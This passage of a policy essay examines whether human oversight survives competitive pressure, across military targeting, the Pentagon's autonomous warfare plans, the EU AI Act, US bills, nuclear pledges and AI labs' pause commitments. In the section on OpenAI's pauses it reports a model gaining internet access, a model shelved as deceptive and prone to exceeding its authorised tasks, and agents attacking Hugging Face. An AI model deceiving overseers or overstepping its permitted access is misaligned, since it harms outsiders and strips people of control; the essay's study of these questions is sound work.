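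If the officers' description is accurate, the oversight was purely nominal, because checking that a target is a man cannot show that he is the wrong man. The army might have been able to check properly. About 230 officers could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in four weeks. Finding that many trained people during a war would have been hard, but the main obstacle seems to have been that commanders wanted targets sooner. However, the accounts are anonymous and come from one army in one war. Reliable measurements of approval times are rare because armies keep them secret.

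### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The president can create the command himself, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, and support in Congress looks doubtful.

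The new command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. The quoted mission doesn't cover who decides to fire, and people could pilot many of the systems remotely. The plan is therefore better evidence of spending priorities than of a decision to drop human approval.

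The way the Pentagon plans to choose its weapons could matter more. Its project leaders wrote in October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat results to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a sensible way to buy weapons, but it is also very close to the selection process that Hendrycks describes. If drones that wait for a pilot keep failing when the enemy jams them, the Pentagon will buy more drones that can attack without one, and nobody will have to decide that people should stop approving attacks.

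The Army is already moving in this direction. It ordered its own command for autonomous systems on 1 October and wants to give priority to buying autonomous artillery, rockets and combat vehicles, among other systems, by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Other planned software reaches further into command. One Pentagon project is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", in the words of a strategy that Breaking Defense (2026) quotes. (A *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

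### Who pays, and who can slow everyone down

In all three fields, speed or cost has pushed people out of individual decisions. What has replaced their approval differs a great deal.

| | Trading | Driverless cars | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the loss from a mistake** | Often the firm, sometimes other investors | Passengers, other road users and the firm | Mostly people near the target |
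| **Who can slow every competitor** | Exchanges and financial regulators | The authorities that issue permits | Nobody with power over both sides |
| **How soon mistakes become visible** | Minutes | At once for a crash, but many millions of miles for a rate of deaths | Sometimes never |

Knight knew within an hour that its program was faulty, and its owners bore the loss. Those are close to ideal conditions for supervision to pay for itself, yet even there firms chose automatic limits over human approval. The flash crash was harder for any one firm to prevent, so exchanges had to act for all of them, which was easy because every order passes through an exchange.

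A taxi company can't escape its regulator either, at least within one state. But slowing a trading race does almost no harm, whereas keeping people at the wheel could lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers as its figures suggest. A regulator who wants to save lives would therefore require a safety driver only until the car is safer without one.

Armies are under more pressure to reduce human supervision than trading firms or carmakers, and less restrains them from doing so. A commander who waits for approval may lose soldiers, while a hasty approval mainly harms strangers, whose deaths may never be recorded as mistakes. No higher authority governs two armies at war, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced binding rules.

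Much of the office work that firms are now giving to AI agents resembles driverless taxis in some ways and weapons in others. A bank that lets agents decide who gets a loan has a regulator, as a taxi company does. But it may take years to find out which loans were bad, and its losses will never show which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

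## Whether rules and promises to keep humans in charge have held

Christiano forecast that autonomous operations would probably win unless competitors coordinate and accept short-term sacrifices. Legislators, armies and AI companies have since tried to do this. California's permits, which keep safety drivers in Tesla's taxis, show that it can work within one state, but the rest of the record is more mixed.

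### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one of the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight of AI. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers, price life insurance or help the police. The supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

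Article 14 mostly requires a human on the loop, someone who monitors the system and can intervene but doesn't have to approve each decision. The exception is when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police and border agencies.

For most high-risk systems, the supplier checks its own compliance before selling, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost a user of such a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, enough for an employer to spend half an hour on each of 400 job applications a year, or for a bank to spend about seven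 seconds on each of 100,000 loan applications.

No company has yet had to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. It moved the date for most of these systems to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems built into products such as medical devices and toys, the rules will apply from August 2028.

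The official reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Competition also played a part, since the package was meant to cut companies' compliance costs and encourage innovation (Mondaq, *The AI Digital Omnibus*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

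The delay could also leave some systems exempt from the rules for years. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14. Still, legislators postponed the requirement rather than repealing it, and according to Legal 500, the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready.

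### What oversight mandates produce

Older policies that require human oversight of government algorithms give some idea of what Article 14 might achieve. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 of these policies in his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also thought that the policies do harm, because human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame from the officials who bought it to the clerk who used it. He would require agencies to provide evidence, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that their form of oversight works, and then to submit their case for public review.

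From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks probably lacked the time and had little encouragement to disagree, though the program may instead have been right in the other cases.

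In a later experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. This is a serious result for Article 14, which is partly meant to protect fundamental rights.

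Oversight has worked better where staff had information of their own. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm to score the risk to each child, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were more likely to overrule a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, unlike the doctors in the diagnosis trials, who had only the same case information as the AI.

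Some laws also give firms a reason to keep a human nominally in charge. New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit of a hiring algorithm if it replaces human discretion or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test. Researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Many of the others may not have used such software, but an employer could also claim that a recruiter makes the real decision, and outsiders could not tell whether that was true.

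Courts can close loopholes in rules that limit automated decisions. EU data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. The credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring that overseers have authority and a way to stop the system. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the article doesn't specify how well overseers must understand the system. The authorities could make the article much stronger by testing overseers with planted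 mistakes, but the Act doesn't require them to.

### Three bills in Congress

No US federal law sets a level of human oversight for AI development. Three bills or drafts before Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The three proposals differ greatly in how much they would strengthen human oversight.

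| Proposal | What it would mean for human supervision | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The regulator could require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Companies would need approval to release an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

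The SAFE AI Act is the only one aimed directly at Christiano's problem. It would let the regulator order companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. According to the sponsors' statement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would impose civil penalties and leave states free to set stricter rules. The regulator would still have to decide what "meaningful" means, but its evaluators would be on site at the companies and could ask engineers to explain what they had approved.

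Timing is the draft's main weakness. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, task length would grow about 23-fold (2^4.5) before most of the Act applied. At the same rate, it would grow 16-fold during the EU's 16-month postponement.

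California may act sooner. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the governor has recommended letting the state cap the computing power a company devotes to AI doing AI research. An inspector can measure computing power much more easily than human understanding. Wiblin argues that the companies couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within a few months to escape such a rule. The proposal isn't law yet, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December.

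### Nuclear weapons, drones and the UN

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The one-sentence statement isn't legally binding, doesn't define control and provides for no inspections. Nobody has reported a breach, though one would be hard to detect from outside the two governments.

The two countries nonetheless have good reasons to keep to it. Both would suffer terribly from a mistaken launch, and neither gains much by launching faster, because submarines at sea can strike back even after an attack has destroyed missiles on land. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system that launched automatically on such a warning would have responded a few minutes sooner and might have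 started a nuclear war.

A person could still lose effective control even if both countries keep their word. A president who has six minutes to decide and sees only what an AI has selected and summarised is in the loop in the same sense as the Polish clerks were.

For other weapons, the United States relies on a directive the Pentagon wrote for itself in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The deputy defense secretary can waive the extra reviews of autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need. By 2025 the directive had survived three changes of president, which isn't very surprising, because it lets commanders do most of what they would want to do in a war.

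International rules have moved more slowly. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. Drone warfare can also change a lot in two years. In Ukraine, jamming gives both armies a strong reason to let drones finish attacks without human control. An inspector who examined a drone afterwards might not be able to tell whether a person had chosen its target.

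### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies made promises before any law required them to. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness, and that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

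This is very close to Christiano's argument, and a leading company is giving it as a reason not to hold back alone. Anthropic had given up little under the promise so far, since it had not announced any pause. But the reasoning is more than an excuse. Anthropic argued in an essay a few months later that a unilateral pause would change which company was in front without giving society a better way to decide what to do. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees that one company stopping alone would accomplish little.

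Other companies had written exceptions into their commitments from the start. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce that it was relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's framework of the same year, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

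Such clauses make sense for each company, and they might discourage a rival from being the first to relax its safeguards. But they make every promise depend on the least careful developer. If a company has five rivals, and each has a 5% chance a year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 23% within a year (1 − 0.95⁵) and 72% within five years. With only one rival, the five-year figure would be 23%. OpenAI's conditions make its clause safer than a simple right to match the worst competitor, if OpenAI applies them honestly to itself.

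Anthropic now says in its essay that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September the heads of the main American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

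Some voluntary steps have already turned out weaker than they sounded. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept its own separate policy.

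### Companies that stopped anyway

OpenAI paused work or withheld a model three times in late summer and autumn 2026, although no law required it to. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

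These decisions are the best evidence that a leading company can hold back despite fierce competition. Competitors could have used the time to catch up, and OpenAI lost a product it had been about to sell. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Wiblin, California's attorney general is suing the company over the attacks. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the shelved model as evidence for their view.

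Without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model as a precaution. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

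In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in November it held back even though it no longer had such a promise. This is some evidence that a company's judgment at the time matters more than what it promised earlier, which isn't reassuring to anyone relying on the promise. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

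Anthropic's voluntary limit is also weaker than the legal limit it wants for everyone. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a legal speed limit on this kind of research, with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes the difference. For a company that produces a new frontier model every six months, 14 days is about 8% of the cycle, whereas 60 to 90 days is a third to a half. We would expect this difference if companies accept small burdens on their own but large ones only when others accept them too.

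Some politicians consider even the longer wait far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and he believes companies can build it safely.

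### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to make a large sacrifice together, such as slowing AI development, may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which made customers' subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The four want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

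The plaintiffs rely mainly on public evidence. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. The complaint also cites the July statement by the companies' employees. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption.

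American courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, however good the reasons. Felstead thinks a formal agreement to pause could well be one of these, since the companies would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

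Safety may not be much of a defence in either case. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the law. A judge might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that. A company that loses pays three times the damages. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the company would owe $360 million.

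The terms that make a pause more likely to hold also increase the risk under antitrust law. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but rivals may carry on. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend. If they promise each other to stop, notify one another and punish anyone who cheats, the pause is most likely to hold, but a plaintiff would have written proof of the agreement. In the two-firm game, a penalty for dropping supervision made cooperation possible, whereas antitrust law can penalise firms for cooperating.

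Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, where he wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part in talks between the companies but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both could be right, because companies can publish their safety practices without agreeing on anything, whereas a joint limit on the pace of development is much harder to defend. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He would prefer a law requiring every developer to stop at a specified threshold, since companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it.

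### Why some measures held

The measures so far differ in several ways that ought to affect whether they last.

| Measure | Who has to hold back | Could outsiders see a breach? | Gain from breaking it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Thousands of firms | Rarely | Reviewers' wages and time | Postponed before it applied |
| Nuclear statement | Two states | Hardly | Small | No known breach |
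| US weapons directive | One military | Sometimes | Large in war, but the directive forbids little | In place since 2012 |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | All armed states | Rarely | Large | Drafting about to begin |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | One company with several strong rivals | Probably | Large | Dropped |
| OpenAI's pauses | One company | Partly | Moderate for a few days | Completed |

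Rules and promises seem to hold mainly when there is little to gain from breaking them. The United States and China give up almost nothing by keeping their nuclear statement, and OpenAI could lose 11 days without serious harm. Anthropic gave up the open-ended pledge, when keeping it might have meant losing its place in the industry. It also helps if breaking a promise could harm everyone, as nuclear war would, but that isn't enough. The heads of several AI companies say a disaster could kill them along with everybody else, yet they have kept racing, perhaps because each believes its own company is more careful than the others.

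Agreement is easier with few competitors, but it isn't guaranteed. Only a handful of companies lead in AI, and their promises still came to depend on one another. Visible breaches matter more when someone has the power to punish them, as California does with taxi companies. No one has that power over two armies at war.

Six cases are too few to separate these causes, and the table makes some of the measures look better than they are. Promises that require little are the easiest to keep, so the survival of the weapons directive isn't evidence of whether a rule that made commanders wait would last. None of the measures has yet required a company or army to keep effective human approval for years while a rival did without it.

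By these standards, a legal waiting period for the few leading developers has better prospects than a general duty to oversee AI. Inspectors can check whether a company waited the required number of days, and every American company would lose about the same amount of time. Chinese developers would lose no time, however, and Amodei puts the American lead over them at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If a company released two frontier models a year and each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed its progress by its full length, the lead would disappear in one to three years. The lead would actually shrink more slowly, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.
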